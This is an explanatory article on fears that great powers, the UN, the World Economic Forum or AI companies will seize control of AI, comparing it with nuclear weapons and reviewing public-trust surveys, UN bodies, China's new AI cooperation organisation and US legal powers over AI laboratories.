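# Fear that great powers or global institutions will seize control of AI, and the comparison with nuclear weapons

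## What is the fear, and who holds it?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does things that used to need a human mind, such as writing, programming and research. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at any given time. A small number of companies, nearly all American or Chinese, build them. Many people fear that control over this technology will pass into even fewer hands. Some suspect one or two powerful governments, and others suspect the United Nations (UN) or the World Economic Forum, a foundation near Geneva best known for its yearly meeting of business and political leaders at Davos. People who discuss the danger often compare AI with nuclear weapons, which a few states hold and most others have promised not to acquire.

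Both the fear and the comparison came up at a UN Security Council meeting on 23 September 2026. The Council had also debated AI almost exactly a year earlier, in a session transcribed in the United Nations' *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (2025). France convened the 2026 meeting, and the speakers included Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI, and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models that anyone can download. Amodei and Altman asked governments for safeguards and asked them to keep AI's power from concentrating in one company or country, according to ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026). Amodei wanted governments to agree that nobody may let AI build biological weapons, find a way to check what models can do, and settle on common standards for testing. ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026)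 reports that Altman also wanted international standards, along with quick reporting of safety incidents and secure channels for sharing them.

Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Council that worries about control gave no reason to pause AI or to "constrain it with new global governance structure". The day before, Donald Trump had told the General Assembly that the United States "rejects" a global attempt to regulate AI, adding that the country was well ahead of China and would stay ahead. Fu Cong, China's ambassador, warned against cliques that make other countries take sides and against major powers pursuing "digital hegemony", though he did not name any of those powers. Jean-Noël Barrot, the French foreign minister, said the world needed to regulate AI now, just as it had needed to regulate the atom at the start of the atomic age.

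Nobody in the chamber defended concentrated power, but the speakers saw it gathering in different places. Altman and Amodei pointed partly to their own industry, and Fu fairly clearly meant Washington. Kratsios objected to global structures, but on the ground that they would hold the technology back rather than seize it.

### Four versions of the fear

People use the word "control" for at least four things in this debate. It can mean ownership of the companies, the models or the compute (the computing power, mainly specialised chips, needed to train and run AI). It can mean the power to stop others from training, releasing or exporting a model. It can mean privileged access, where a few people use the strongest systems and everybody else gets a weaker version or nothing. And it can mean control over what AI says, which matters more as people turn to chatbots instead of newspapers. An argument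 that answers a fear about one kind of control may not answer fears about the others. For instance, the fact that the UN owns no frontier model is unlikely to reassure somebody who worries about how a chatbot's answers are worded.

People who fear a private elite mostly suspect the World Economic Forum. One of them is the American broadcaster Glenn Beck, who had already attacked the Forum's "Great Reset", a programme for rebuilding economies after the pandemic, and extended the attack to AI and other emerging technologies in the 2023 book *Dark Future*. This version of the fear is mainly about ownership and privileged access. Rich people who already know one another would own the systems, use the best of them, and set the terms for everybody else in meetings that no voter can influence. Much of what circulates about the Forum is conspiracy theory, but a person can reject all of that and still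 worry that very wealthy people might own the most useful technology of the age and answer to nobody for it.

*The UN Wants The Keys To AI*, an article from the Christian website Prophecy News Watch, states the UN version of the fear unusually explicitly. SeekAndFind (2026), a user of the conservative American forum Free Republic, posted it there in September 2026, two days before the Council met. The article starts from things the UN has done in public. The UN has set up a scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, and its Global Digital Compact, a statement of shared aims, asks for more international governance of AI and also addresses misinformation and hate speech. The article then describes a process in which dialogue leads to panels, panels to principles, and principles to standards that governments copy into national law. Companies that sell in hundreds of jurisdictions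 then change their models to comply, until a chatbot's account of Jerusalem, or of a disputed election, reflects UN judgements.

Control here means control over what AI says. The article ends with the Book of Revelation and a ruler who decides who may buy or sell, but its argument is worth considering even for readers who do not share that belief. The writer insists that the process needs no secret meetings, unlike most writing about shadowy elites, and international standards do sometimes spread in roughly this way. The argument is weakest where it expects governments to turn recommendations into law. Governments must choose to do so, and the one with most of the leading Western AI companies on its territory had announced, within two days of the post, that it would not. The investor Peter Thiel has voiced a related secular fear, that alarm about technology will bring about a world government.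 That would involve a veto over AI itself, and the wording of its answers would be a minor issue.

Fu Cong voiced the fear that a single great power will take control of AI. A great power is a state strong enough to shape world affairs, which for AI means chiefly the United States and China. According to Xinhua's *Humanity should use, govern emerging technologies in responsible manner* (2026), Fu returned to the theme in the Security Council on 24 November, speaking against technological barriers, bloc confrontation, and states that use a technological lead to violate the sovereignty of others. The fear is that one country would have a veto and privileged access, deciding who may buy the chips and run the best models, and on what conditions. Fu's remedy in September was open-source AI, which in practice mostly means open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters so that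 anyone with the hardware can run and alter them. Chinese companies favour that approach, and Xinhua is a Chinese state agency, so the principle also serves China's national interest. Trump's position likewise serves his own country's interest, and his promise to keep America's lead is close to what Fu was complaining about.

Americans have their own form of this fear, in which the power is China. Another form is domestic: a government gains control of AI inside its own borders, perhaps by nationalisation (taking ownership of a company or an industry), which some people openly call for. In practice, these versions overlap. Fu wants the UN to be the main channel for governing technology, which is what the Prophecy News Watch writer dreads, and one of the first readers to reply on Free Republic changed the headline so that China wanted the UN to have the keys.

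The remaining fear is that the AI companies themselves will hold too much control. BNN Bloomberg's *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026) quotes Altman telling the Council that the most important decisions could not come from "labs in San Francisco alone". He also described one possible future as a world of concentrated power and opaque decisions. Ed Miliband, the British foreign secretary, agreed that governments could not leave the job of preventing disaster to the firms. This version of the fear requires the least forecasting, because the companies already own their models and decide who may use them, when, and in what form. It is odd that the companies' own leaders voice it. Altman and Amodei may mean what they say, and they may also see that rules shaped around the biggest firms' own testing would suit those firms. Their conduct that month does not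 settle the question. Before the session, the two had called for a slower pace of AI development, as ABC News' *AI CEOs to brief UN Security Council on Wednesday* (2026) reported. Within a week of those calls, both companies had released new models.

### The nuclear comparison and the case for early restraint

Barrot's comparison rests on some real similarities. Nuclear science and AI are both dual-use, meaning that they have both peaceful and military or harmful uses. Power stations and bombs rely on the same physics, and a model that can find flaws in software helps both people who repair them and people who exploit them to break in. A few states also acquired nuclear weapons first, then worked to prevent proliferation, the spread of a weapon or dangerous capability to more holders. Somebody who fears a seizure of AI can read that history as a forecast that the first powers to develop the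 technology will keep it for themselves and tell everybody else, in the name of safety, that it is too dangerous to share.

People who want governments to restrain AI look to the same nuclear history for examples to follow. In 1946 the United States proposed international control of atomic energy, which would have put the dangerous parts of the technology under a body with authority over individual states. Later agreements were more modest and left the weapons with the states that had them, but they included verification, which lets the parties check that the others are complying. Amodei's request for a way to check what AI models can do belongs to this tradition. The nuclear comparison therefore adds to the fear of concentrated control and also supplies designs for such control, which is part of why arguments about it so often return to the same points.

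Early restraint means limiting or delaying a technology before rivals have committed themselves to a race for it. The argument for it is that holding back is easier when nobody has yet built the thing they would have to give up. The race may be an arms race, in which rivals build up weapons in response to one another, or a technology race, in which they compete to be first to develop something, whether or not it is a weapon. Either can start without anybody wanting it, through what scholars of international relations call a security dilemma: one state takes steps to protect itself, others feel threatened and respond in kind, and the first state then has more reason to worry than before. Once the race is under way, each side has budgets, factories and careers that depend on continuing it.

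Supporters of the argument add that the prize, superintelligence, could be unusually large. Superintelligence here means AI that outperforms the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. (Since September 2026 the US administration has also used "Super Intelligence" as its name for all AI, which can cause confusion.) If no rival could catch up with the first state to build such a system, every rival would have a reason to hurry and to cut corners on safety. Altman was hopeful in the Council, saying that countries that compete, and do not much like each other, have come together before over a powerful new technology. He also denied that competition left OpenAI unable to hold back, said that the company had slowed down on its own in the past, and promised that it would do so again.

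The case for early restraint faces three difficulties. A state that holds back while its rival does not may lose badly, and it can only know what the rival is doing if verification works. It may already be too late to call restraint "early", when an American president tells the General Assembly how far ahead of China the United States is. Any agreement to hold back also needs somebody who can inspect and somebody who can refuse, and the power to refuse is a veto over AI, so a person can accept the whole case for restraint and still fear where it leads.

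### Whom the public trusts

The best evidence on how widely people share these suspicions comes from surveys about regulation, and the largest detailed set of figures is in Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* (2025). Pew, an American polling organisation, asked people in 25 countries whether they trusted the European Union (EU), the United States, China and their own country to regulate the use of AI effectively. It surveyed 28,333 adults outside the United States between January and April 2025, by telephone in most of the richer countries, face to face in most of the others and through an online panel in Australia. It put the trust questions to 3,605 adults in the United States in March. According to Axios' *Americans lead the world in AI anxiety* (2025), the possible answers were "a lot of" trust, "some", "not too much" and "no trust". Pew counted the first two as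 trusting.

| To regulate AI effectively | Median across 25 countries: trust | Median: do not trust | Americans: trust | Americans: do not trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | 53% | 34% | 43% | 40% |
| United States | 37% | 48% | 44% | 47% |
| China | 27% | 60% | 13% | 76% |

The 53% figure for the EU is a median, the middle value when Pew ranks the 25 national percentages. It gives Greece the same weight as India, so it is not the share of all people in the 25 countries who trust the EU. Trust varied widely between countries. Six in ten or more trusted the United States in Nigeria, Israel, India and Kenya, while most European publics did not. Only 7% of Japanese adults trusted China.

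People trusted their own governments about as much as they trusted the EU, with a median of 55% and a range from 22% in Greece to 89% in India. In most of these countries, people seemed more comfortable with a regulator at home than with a foreign great power. This fits Fu's version of the fear better than the domestic version, in which people mainly fear their own state. The fit is loose, because people can trust a government to write rules for AI without wanting it to own the companies.

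The answers probably reflect, in good part, whether people already liked the government they were asked about. In Turkey, 57% of those who liked the United States trusted it to regulate AI, compared with 12% of those who did not. In Poland, 61% of people with a favourable view of the EU trusted it to regulate AI, compared with 17% of those with an unfavourable view. Among Americans surveyed two months after a Republican president took office, 54% of Republicans and people who lean Republican trusted their own country to regulate AI, compared with 36% of Democrats and people who lean Democratic.

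Pew returned to the subject in 2026 with a survey of 37 countries, reported in *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (Lippert et al., 2026). *Do people trust China more than the US on AI?* (The News International, 2026) says that more than 50,000 people took part between February and June, and that the order of trust had reversed. Across seven middle-income countries, a median of 43% trusted China to regulate AI, compared with 35% for the United States and 34% for the EU. China ranked first in countries including Bangladesh, Malaysia, Pakistan and Sri Lanka.

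The rise from 27% in 2025 to 43% in 2026 does not show that trust in China has jumped, because the two medians come from different sets of countries. The 2025 median came from 25 countries, ten of them in Europe, and the 2026 one from seven middle-income countries, several of which were not in the earlier survey. Chinese state television promoted the result anyway. CGTN's *China leads US and EU in trust to regulate AI* (2026) describes the comparison as covering twelve countries and regions, so the seven are presumably part of a larger group, though one still far short of all 37. Trust in China has probably risen somewhat, though. Another Pew report, *People in Many Countries Now View China More Positively Than the U.S* (Miner, 2026), found that opinion of China had recently improved and opinion of the United States had worsened, and Pew's earlier figures show that trust in a country on AI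 closely follows general opinion of it.

A June 2026 poll conflicts with Pew's results. The research firm Public First questioned 18,000 people in 15 countries. *The world thinks China is winning the AI race* (Constantin, 2026) reports that most saw China as ahead of the United States in AI capability, though China still trailed on trust. Differences in the countries and questions may explain the conflict. Claims about which great power the world trusts more with AI deserve some caution until someone asks the same question in the same countries in successive years.

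The headline finding of Euronews' *AI has failed to win people's trust. Its makers?* (2026) is that people trust AI's makers even less than they trust AI. In Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 66% of Americans wanted more regulation and 12% wanted less. Navigator is a progressive polling project, but 61% of Republicans also wanted more regulation, and the overall figure had risen six points since December 2025. The regulators respondents trusted most were independent experts outside both government and the AI industry. An older result, which dev.ua's *The world does not trust the US and China in regulating AI* takes from Stanford HAI's *The 2026 AI Index Report* (2026), is that in all 50 states more people worried that regulation would be too weak than that it would go too far. Some Americans evidently fear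 overbearing control, but fear of too little control is more common.

The evidence about global institutions is thinner and only indirect. The Rockefeller Foundation, an American charity, commissioned a poll in 34 countries in July and August 2026. It found that trust in global institutions had risen while comfort with the US had fallen (Shalal, 2026, *Poll shows rising trust in global institutions, less comfort with US*), and that China's standing as a leader had slipped as well (Ruberry, 2026, *Global survey finds sinking trust in US, Chinese leadership*). The rise in trust is hard to reconcile with the idea of a worldwide revolt against supranational bodies. But the poll was about world affairs in general, and someone may well trust the UN to deliver food aid without wanting it to have any control over AI.

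These surveys show almost nothing about attitudes to the Forum. Pew Research Center asked people about the EU, the United States, China and their own country, but not about the Forum or the UN. The closest evidence comes from Germany, where 43% of people who supported the right-wing populist party Alternative for Germany trusted the EU to regulate AI, compared with 78% of everyone else. The party's supporters were more likely than other Germans to trust the United States, so they do not seem to object to every powerful regulator. Perhaps they object to one that stands above their own nation, and perhaps some of them feel the same about the Forum. But unlike the Forum, the EU has an elected parliament and passes binding laws, so opinion of one is a poor guide to opinion of the other.

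Pew's question also includes the word "effectively", so a person who thinks the EU is too weak to restrain AI companies and a person who thinks it is becoming a tyranny would both answer "no trust". To learn how many people fear the Forum, a pollster would have to ask whether they have heard of it, what they believe it can do, and whether they expect it to gain control of AI.

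## What power do the World Economic Forum and the United Nations have over AI?

The World Economic Forum is a private foundation under Swiss law, based in Cologny, near Geneva. Klaus Schwab, a German business professor, founded it in 1971 as a conference for European managers. Switzerland recognised it as an international body in 2015, which made its standing more official but gave it no authority over anyone. Its members and partners are mostly large companies, and it has no member states. The World Economic Forum's *Annual Report 2025–2026* (2026) lists income from membership, partnership and registration. Press reports have put the annual fee at roughly 60,000 Swiss francs for an ordinary member and 600,000 for a top-tier partner.

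The Forum's leadership has been unsettled. Schwab stepped down in April 2025 after more than five decades in charge. Larry Fink, chief executive of the asset manager BlackRock, and André Hoffmann, vice-chairman of the drug company Roche, now share the chair. In February 2026 they announced that Børge Brende was leaving as president and that Alois Zwinggi would fill in, according to the World Economic Forum's *Press Statement from Co-Chairs André Hoffmann and Larry Fink* (2026). On 4 December the trustees voted unanimously to offer the chair to Christine Lagarde, president of the European Central Bank, who would start in the second half of March 2027, as Xinhua's *Christine Lagarde elected chair of World Economic Forum* (2026) reports. Hotz (2026) notes in *EZB-Präsidentin Christine Lagarde ist neue WEF-Chefin* that Lagarde is also interested in the French presidency, and that if she won in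 April, the Forum would need a new chair after about two months.

People who distrust the Forum often point to leaders like Fink and Lagarde. Fink's firm manages trillions of dollars, and Lagarde leads the council that sets interest rates for the euro area. But they hold that power through BlackRock and the European Central Bank, and the Forum does not have it. Lagarde will also have left the bank before she becomes the Forum's chair.

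### The Forum's work on AI

The Forum's main AI project is the AI Global Alliance, which it launched in June 2023 as the AI Governance Alliance. The World Economic Forum's *About the AI Global Alliance* reports 603 members from more than 500 organisations. Every entry in its timeline after the launch is a report, a series of papers or a meeting. The alliance still covers governance, but much of its recent output is advice to managers. In October 2024 it published a report on policy and regulation for generative AI, and in June 2026 it published one on how companies can reorganise themselves around AI.

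A steering committee advises on and reviews this output. The World Economic Forum's *Our Partners* lists 15 members. Ten come from companies, including Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Meta and IBM. Three are ministers, from Rwanda, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, and two are professors, at Oxford and at Tsinghua University in Beijing. None comes from a civil-society group, although the Forum includes civil society among the groups that the alliance unites. Companies that build frontier AI therefore review the Forum's advice on how to govern it, and if either influences the other, the companies probably influence the Forum.

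Some of the World Economic Forum's other projects relate more closely to the fears about what AI says. Its annual report describes a platform where regulators meet industry leaders, and a coalition that tries to reduce harmful online content through shared standards. People who think content is too often called harmful because the authorities dislike it have reason to watch that coalition. It can recommend standards, but companies can legally ignore them.

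### How the Forum became a villain

The current suspicion of the Forum dates mostly from 2020. Tulp (2023), in *Davos conspiracy theories*, describes how the Forum's Great Reset became shorthand for a supposed plot to use lockdowns and vaccine mandates to take away people's rights while they were frightened. The phrase "Great Reset" came up about 20 times on Fox News in 2020, 30 times in 2021 and more than 60 times in 2022, according to a tally Tulp cites. In 2022 the broadcaster Alex Jones published a book about it, and a Christian nationalist roadshow displayed Schwab's face on a large screen among its villains.

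Some of the stories distort real material, such as the claim that the Forum wants to make people eat insects, which misrepresents an article that once appeared on its website. Others had no basis, such as the claim that the Forum had "appointed" Kevin McCarthy speaker of the US House of Representatives before the House voted. Davos has hundreds of public sessions but also a good deal of private deal-making, which helps such stories spread. Kathleen Hall Jamieson, who studies misinformation at the University of Pennsylvania, told Tulp that people readily fill that sort of information gap with narratives. Alex Friedfeld of the Anti-Defamation League, which tracks extremism, warned that blaming a group for everything bad in the world makes violence against it seem more plausible. The Forum watches for direct threats.

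In August 2023, an Instagram user shared a video with text claiming that Schwab "openly calls for AI technology to replace Democratic elections". The caption asked who would be programming "our new #AI overlords". *World Economic Forum's Klaus Schwab didn't call for AI to replace elections* (Cercone, 2023) traced the footage, which came by way of Alex Jones's show, to a 2017 interview in which Schwab posed a series of hypotheticals on stage with Google co-founder Sergey Brin. Schwab asked whether the audience might have brain implants in ten years. He then suggested that technology might become so good at prediction that people would ask why they needed elections, since everyone would already know the result, and asked, "Can you imagine such a world?" Brin replied that people might also ask why they needed elected leaders at all, and said that Schwab was "venturing into profound questions".

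Cercone was right to rate the claim false, because Schwab asked a question and recommended nothing. The exchange is still a little uncomfortable to read, because two very influential men discussed the end of elections as a curiosity. A viewer could reasonably have wanted one of them to say that it would be bad. The caption's question about who would program the AI was also fair. The video blamed Schwab, but the person on stage with a real role in programming AI was Brin, whose company builds frontier models.

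### Criticism that needs no plot

The stronger criticisms of the Forum start with things it does openly. Companies pay to belong, and those that pay most get the closest contact with the ministers and officials who come to Davos. A trade union or a poor country's health ministry may be invited, but it is very unlikely to buy a top-tier partnership. The Forum also helps choose which subjects these people discuss and in what terms, a role that no electorate gave it or can take away.

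The third complaint concerns the partnership that the Forum and the UN signed in June 2019. It covered six subjects, including digital cooperation, which involved dialogue and standards for governing digital technology. Hundreds of civil-society groups asked the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, to end it, arguing that it gave corporations privileged access to a body that belongs to governments and their citizens. The agreement gave the Forum no vote or authority within the UN, but it did give a company-funded organisation recognised access to the people who draft UN policy.

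The Forum replies that it brings people together and does not govern them. It calls itself impartial and free of special interests. In their joint statement in the annual report, Fink and Hoffmann argue that "trusted forums" for business, government, academia and civil society still have an important role in a more fragmented world. This is a good answer to people who think Davos issues orders, but a weaker one to people who object to the Forum's fees, because an organisation can sincerely try to be impartial and still hear mostly from those who pay for it.

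### The UN's panel and its Dialogue

Fear of UN control seems more plausible than fear of control by the World Economic Forum, because nearly every state belongs to the UN and its Charter is a binding treaty. But the two bodies the UN has created for AI are weak. They originated in a September 2024 proposal by a UN advisory group for a scientific panel, like those that assess climate change and atomic radiation, and a regular policy discussion that would draw on the panel's work. Spain and Costa Rica then led months of negotiation, according to *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank.

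The General Assembly, in which every member state has one vote, created both bodies by consensus in August 2025. The United States let the resolution pass without a vote. The same day, however, it demanded a vote on a routine text about cooperation with a group of former Soviet states and was the only country to vote against it, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*.

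By February 2026 the American position had hardened. The United States asked for a recorded vote when the General Assembly appointed the 40 experts of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The Assembly approved the appointments by 117 votes to 2, with Paraguay joining the United States against and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. The other 72 or so of the UN's 193 members cast no recorded vote. Ukraine objected to one panel member, a Russian nominee who, its delegate said, helped to run a leading state-owned bank.

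The experts serve for three years in a personal capacity, so they are not supposed to represent their governments. Their job is to write an annual report summarizing existing research on AI's opportunities, risks and effects. They have no power to demand a company's data or enter a laboratory. The UK's delegate asked them to publish their rules for handling evidence and disagreement, arguing that people will use the panel's reports only if they trust them.

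The other body, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, is a yearly meeting of governments, companies and others. It covers safety, the lack of AI skills and equipment in poorer countries, the compatibility of national rules, and AI's social and economic effects. Military uses are outside its remit, so it does not cover the applications most comparable to nuclear weapons. It first met in Geneva in July 2026. TNW's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) reports that American delegates there argued that heavy regulation would stifle breakthroughs, while Chinese delegates presented their country's cheap open models as a public good.

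Neither the panel nor the Dialogue can bind a state. The UN General Assembly created them, and on a matter like this it can only make recommendations to governments, so it cannot give either body the power to do more. They have even less power over companies, which are not UN members and answer to the laws of the countries where they operate. Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean, concludes that these initiatives cannot lead to legally binding rules and adds that nobody at the UN is discussing a treaty to regulate AI. Both bodies also lack inspectors, unlike the International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks nuclear sites.

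The Security Council is the exception, because under the Charter it can impose sanctions that every member must apply and can authorise the use of force. But each of its five permanent members, which include the United States and China, can veto such a decision. Either country could therefore block a binding UN order against its own AI. The five could, in principle, agree on rules for everybody else, but control would then lie with those great powers rather than with the UN itself.

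### Washington's objection and the case for the UN

The United States stated its position most clearly at a summit in New Delhi in February 2026. "We totally reject global governance of AI," said the White House science adviser in Kratsios (2026), *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*. Kratsios argued that bureaucracies would slow the adoption of a technology that could make people much richer, and that a focus on speculative risks would protect dominant companies and shut developing countries out. Kratsios also argued that governments should make rules locally to suit their own peoples. On the nuclear comparison, Kratsios said that fear had kept the world from the abundance nuclear power could have brought, and that the world should not repeat the mistake with AI.

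Kratsios had already rejected "centralized control and global governance" of AI in the Security Council in September 2025, CSIS reports, and had dismissed existential risk (a threat to humanity's survival) as an "ideological fixation". In the New Delhi speech, he also warned that centralising AI in the name of safety would raise the danger of "tyrannical control". This is close to the Prophecy News Watch writer's fear, but it came from the government of the country with the world's most powerful AI industry. The American delegate at the General Assembly made a narrower, legal version of the argument, calling the panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence".

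It is hard to see overreach in a body whose main duty is to summarise research. The worry makes more sense if it is about what such panels could lead to. Analysts at CSIS also describe a plainer motive: the administration wants the world to adopt American chips, models and standards, and sees international bodies as places where China can get in the way. Kratsios told the summit that America made "the gold standard in AI" and offered other countries help in buying it, while insisting that they would remain in charge of their own systems. A country that runs its public services on American AI may well remain in charge on most days, but it would still depend on American suppliers for something important.

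The rejection leaves room for some coordination. In June 2026 Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, called the White House "highly skeptical of supranational bodies in the business of governance" but said it was discussing coordination with other countries on cyberattacks, threats to infrastructure and deepfakes. Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on 'real-world harms'* reports that he said the administration had not yet settled on a course.

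Supporters of the UN's role point out that AI crosses borders. Spain's delegate told the Assembly that AI makes countries dependent on one another in ways no state can manage alone, and quoted the Spanish prime minister: "AI may be unstoppable, but it cannot be ungovernable." Guterres has stressed that the Dialogue gives every country a place in the discussion for the first time. Uruguay, speaking for the Group of 77 (a bloc of developing countries) and China, wanted to include poorer countries fairly in decisions about AI's future and to use the technology for public services, education and health.

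Very little of this is about restricting AI. Most of the developing countries that voted for the panel want more AI, sooner and on better terms. Some of them are not democracies, and they might still support rules that other people would find oppressive. But they are pushing the UN to spread the technology, and anyone who expects it to restrict access has to explain how it would do so against the wishes of most of its members.

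### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China has started its own body, the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Premier Li Qiang proposed it in July 2025, and representatives of 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. WAICO is outside the UN system, according to Caixin Global's *China launches Shanghai-based AI governance body with 29 founding nations* (2026), although Guterres attended the ceremony. The next day he called it a "natural development" of an AI initiative that Xi Jinping had put forward in 2023, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026), and said that "a handful of countries or a handful of companies" could not govern AI.

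Eight more countries joined soon afterwards. SESEC, a European project that monitors Chinese standards, lists the 37 members in *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*: 16 that it counts as Asian (including Russia), 13 in Africa, five in Latin America and the Caribbean, and three in Europe (Belarus, Serbia and Georgia). The list includes Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan, Iran, Kenya and South Africa, but not India. No Western country has joined, and India's World, a foreign-affairs magazine, expects none to. By November the Chinese foreign ministry counted 38 founding members. 曹 and 孙 (2026) report in *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织* that China had just become the first to ratify the agreement.

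Under the agreement, as Magliveras describes it, the organisation may deal only with civilian AI. Its tasks are to match countries that need AI with those that can supply it, train people, support open-source development, and coordinate members' strategies, rules and technical standards. A Council of all the members makes decisions and a Secretariat carries them out. At least two-thirds of the members must attend. They decide by consensus or, if every effort to reach it fails, by a two-thirds majority of those present and voting. Members pay according to a scale borrowed from the Universal Postal Union. Other governments, companies and individuals may also contribute if the Council approves and the money does not distort the organisation's aims. A member can leave with a year's notice.

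None of these tasks involves inspecting a laboratory, licensing a model or punishing a member. Magliveras thinks the Council might one day adopt binding principles without a new treaty, and that the UN would then find them hard to ignore, but this is still speculation about a very new body. The agreement comes into force after only three ratifications, and Magliveras warns that an organisation with three members would defeat its purpose.

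China proposed the organisation, hosts it and has done most of the work so far, which raises the question of whether it is an instrument of Chinese policy. *China's Pivot on Global AI* (Basu, 2026) places Beijing's recent AI diplomacy within a wider effort to reshape the norms and institutions that govern the technology. Semafor's *Token diplomacy* reports that Xi has promised to use the organisation to help align global rules and technical standards. On paper, though, China has no veto in the organisation's Council, and Brazil and Indonesia did not join to take instructions from Beijing. The United States is also gathering partners, through a technology group called Pax Silica that the Semafor article mentions.

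Two of the experts in CEIAS's *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), a collection of comments from a Slovak institute for Asian studies, disagree about how much the organisation matters. Michael Caster of ARTICLE 19, which campaigns for freedom of expression, thinks it can be effective without replacing anything, because training officials, setting technical standards and building networks gradually change what governments accept as good practice. In Caster's view, the practice it promotes is state control of information. Veronika Blablová, a researcher at the institute, sees it more as a container for projects China was already running with individual countries. Blablová expects China to gain partners and openings for Chinese AI, and expects norms to spread more through the models and equipment than through documents.

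Blablová's reading fits the agreement better, since so much of the agreement concerns supply and training. But the two accounts are compatible in the longer run, because a ministry whose staff learned about AI in Shanghai and whose systems run on Chinese models will probably find Chinese standards the most convenient to adopt.

### Command and influence

To control AI, any of these bodies would have to be able to make others do what they would rather not do. It would need at least some of the following: the chips and data centres, the laboratories and their models, enough money to buy or build those things, laws that courts will enforce, and force to use when the laws fail.

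| What command would take | World Economic Forum | UN panel and Global Dialogue | World AI Cooperation Organization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips and data centres | None | None | None of its own |
| Laboratories and models | None; some of its member companies have them | None | None of its own; Chinese companies have them |
| Money | Company fees, far too little to build frontier AI | No budget for building AI | Members' payments and approved gifts |
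| Law | None | None | No enforcement; might agree rules for its members |
| Force | None | None | None |

The UN and the Forum have far less to spend than the largest AI companies. Kratsios told the New Delhi summit that America's four largest AI companies planned to spend nearly $700 billion on AI infrastructure in 2026. The UN's regular budget, which covers work ranging from peace missions run by diplomats to human rights, is under $4 billion a year, and the Forum's income is a fraction of that. If the table included the Security Council, it would have entries in the rows for law and force, though any permanent member can veto the Council's use of those powers.

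All three bodies do have influence. They can change what other people think is normal, prudent or respectable, but those people remain free to refuse. For example, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a club of mostly rich countries, has a recommendation on AI that binds nobody. But the European Union's AI Act defines an "AI system" in terms very close to the OECD's, and companies that sell in Europe now have to take that wording into account. It became binding only when European legislators, whom voters can remove, put it into law.

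The Prophecy News Watch article describes the same route, and Caster's account of the Shanghai organisation is similar, though the two writers would agree on little else. The UN has little of this in place so far. It has a panel to write reports and a meeting to discuss them, but no treaty is in preparation and the leading AI power is opposed. Companies and governments can move much faster. A developer can, in an afternoon, change how its chatbot answers a question about Jerusalem, and the government of the country where it works can pass a law about it.

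## How could a great power take control of AI development?

A government with AI laboratories on its territory has power over their offices, staff, bank accounts and data centres, unlike the UN or the World Economic Forum. It may not need a new law to use that power. The United States has old laws that Congress wrote with steel, uranium and aircraft parts in mind, and officials have begun to apply some of them to AI. China has newer laws, and its courts are unlikely to stop the government from using them.

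### Ownership and a new Manhattan Project

Nationalisation would give a government the most complete control. The government would choose the laboratory's directors, hold the trained parameters of its models and decide who could use them. Researchers could still resign, which would matter more than it would in an industry such as coal mining. In the United States, Congress could pass a law to take a company over, but the Fifth Amendment to the Constitution would require the government to pay fair compensation. A president acting alone has much less power to do this. Harry Truman seized the country's steel mills in 1952 to prevent a strike during the Korean War, and the Supreme Court ruled against the seizure because Congress had not authorised it.

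A government can buy shares in a company more easily than it can take the company over. In August 2025 the Trump administration took about 10% of the chipmaker Intel, mostly in exchange for grants the government had already promised. A stake of that size gives the government influence over the company but not control, and the government has not taken over any frontier AI laboratory.

People who want a state-led AI programme often name it after the Manhattan Project, the American wartime effort to build the atomic bomb. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach advanced AI first (Gibbons 2026, *The Manhattan Project Mindset*). In February 2025 Chris Wright, the energy secretary, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" while visiting Oak Ridge, a laboratory that began as part of the original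 project.

These proposals were less of a takeover than they sound. The commission wanted to give AI, cloud and data-centre companies long government contracts and priority access to the supplies they needed. Companies like OpenAI and Google would receive public money but stay in charge of their own work. By contrast, the army directed the work on the bomb as well as paying for it, although contractors such as DuPont employed most of the workers. Wright's department has since started the Genesis Mission, which connects the national laboratories' computers and data with private companies' models and also leaves the companies in private hands.

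### Emergency production powers

The commission's plan relies on the Defense Production Act of 1950 for priority over other customers. The act lets the president make companies accept government orders and fill them before any others, and direct scarce materials to national defence. If the president applied it to AI, the government could get first use of a laboratory's compute, or a favoured company could get chips while a rival waits.

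The US government has used the Defense Production Act on AI only in a mild way. Joe Biden relied on it in *Executive Order 14110* (2023), which required companies training the largest models to report their safety tests and security measures. Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

According to press reports in February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act more harshly, by making Anthropic supply its model on the military's terms. He chose a different punishment, so the courts did not have to decide whether the act allows this. The government can ordinarily use the act to make a firm sell it a product already sold to everyone, but making a firm retrain a model without its safeguards is closer to making it build a new product, and lawyers could dispute for years whether the act covers that.

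### Secrecy law

American officials can classify information that the government owns or controls, or that others produce for it. A private laboratory's own research usually falls outside these categories. The Atomic Energy Act made an exception for the design of nuclear weapons, but Congress has passed nothing similar for AI.

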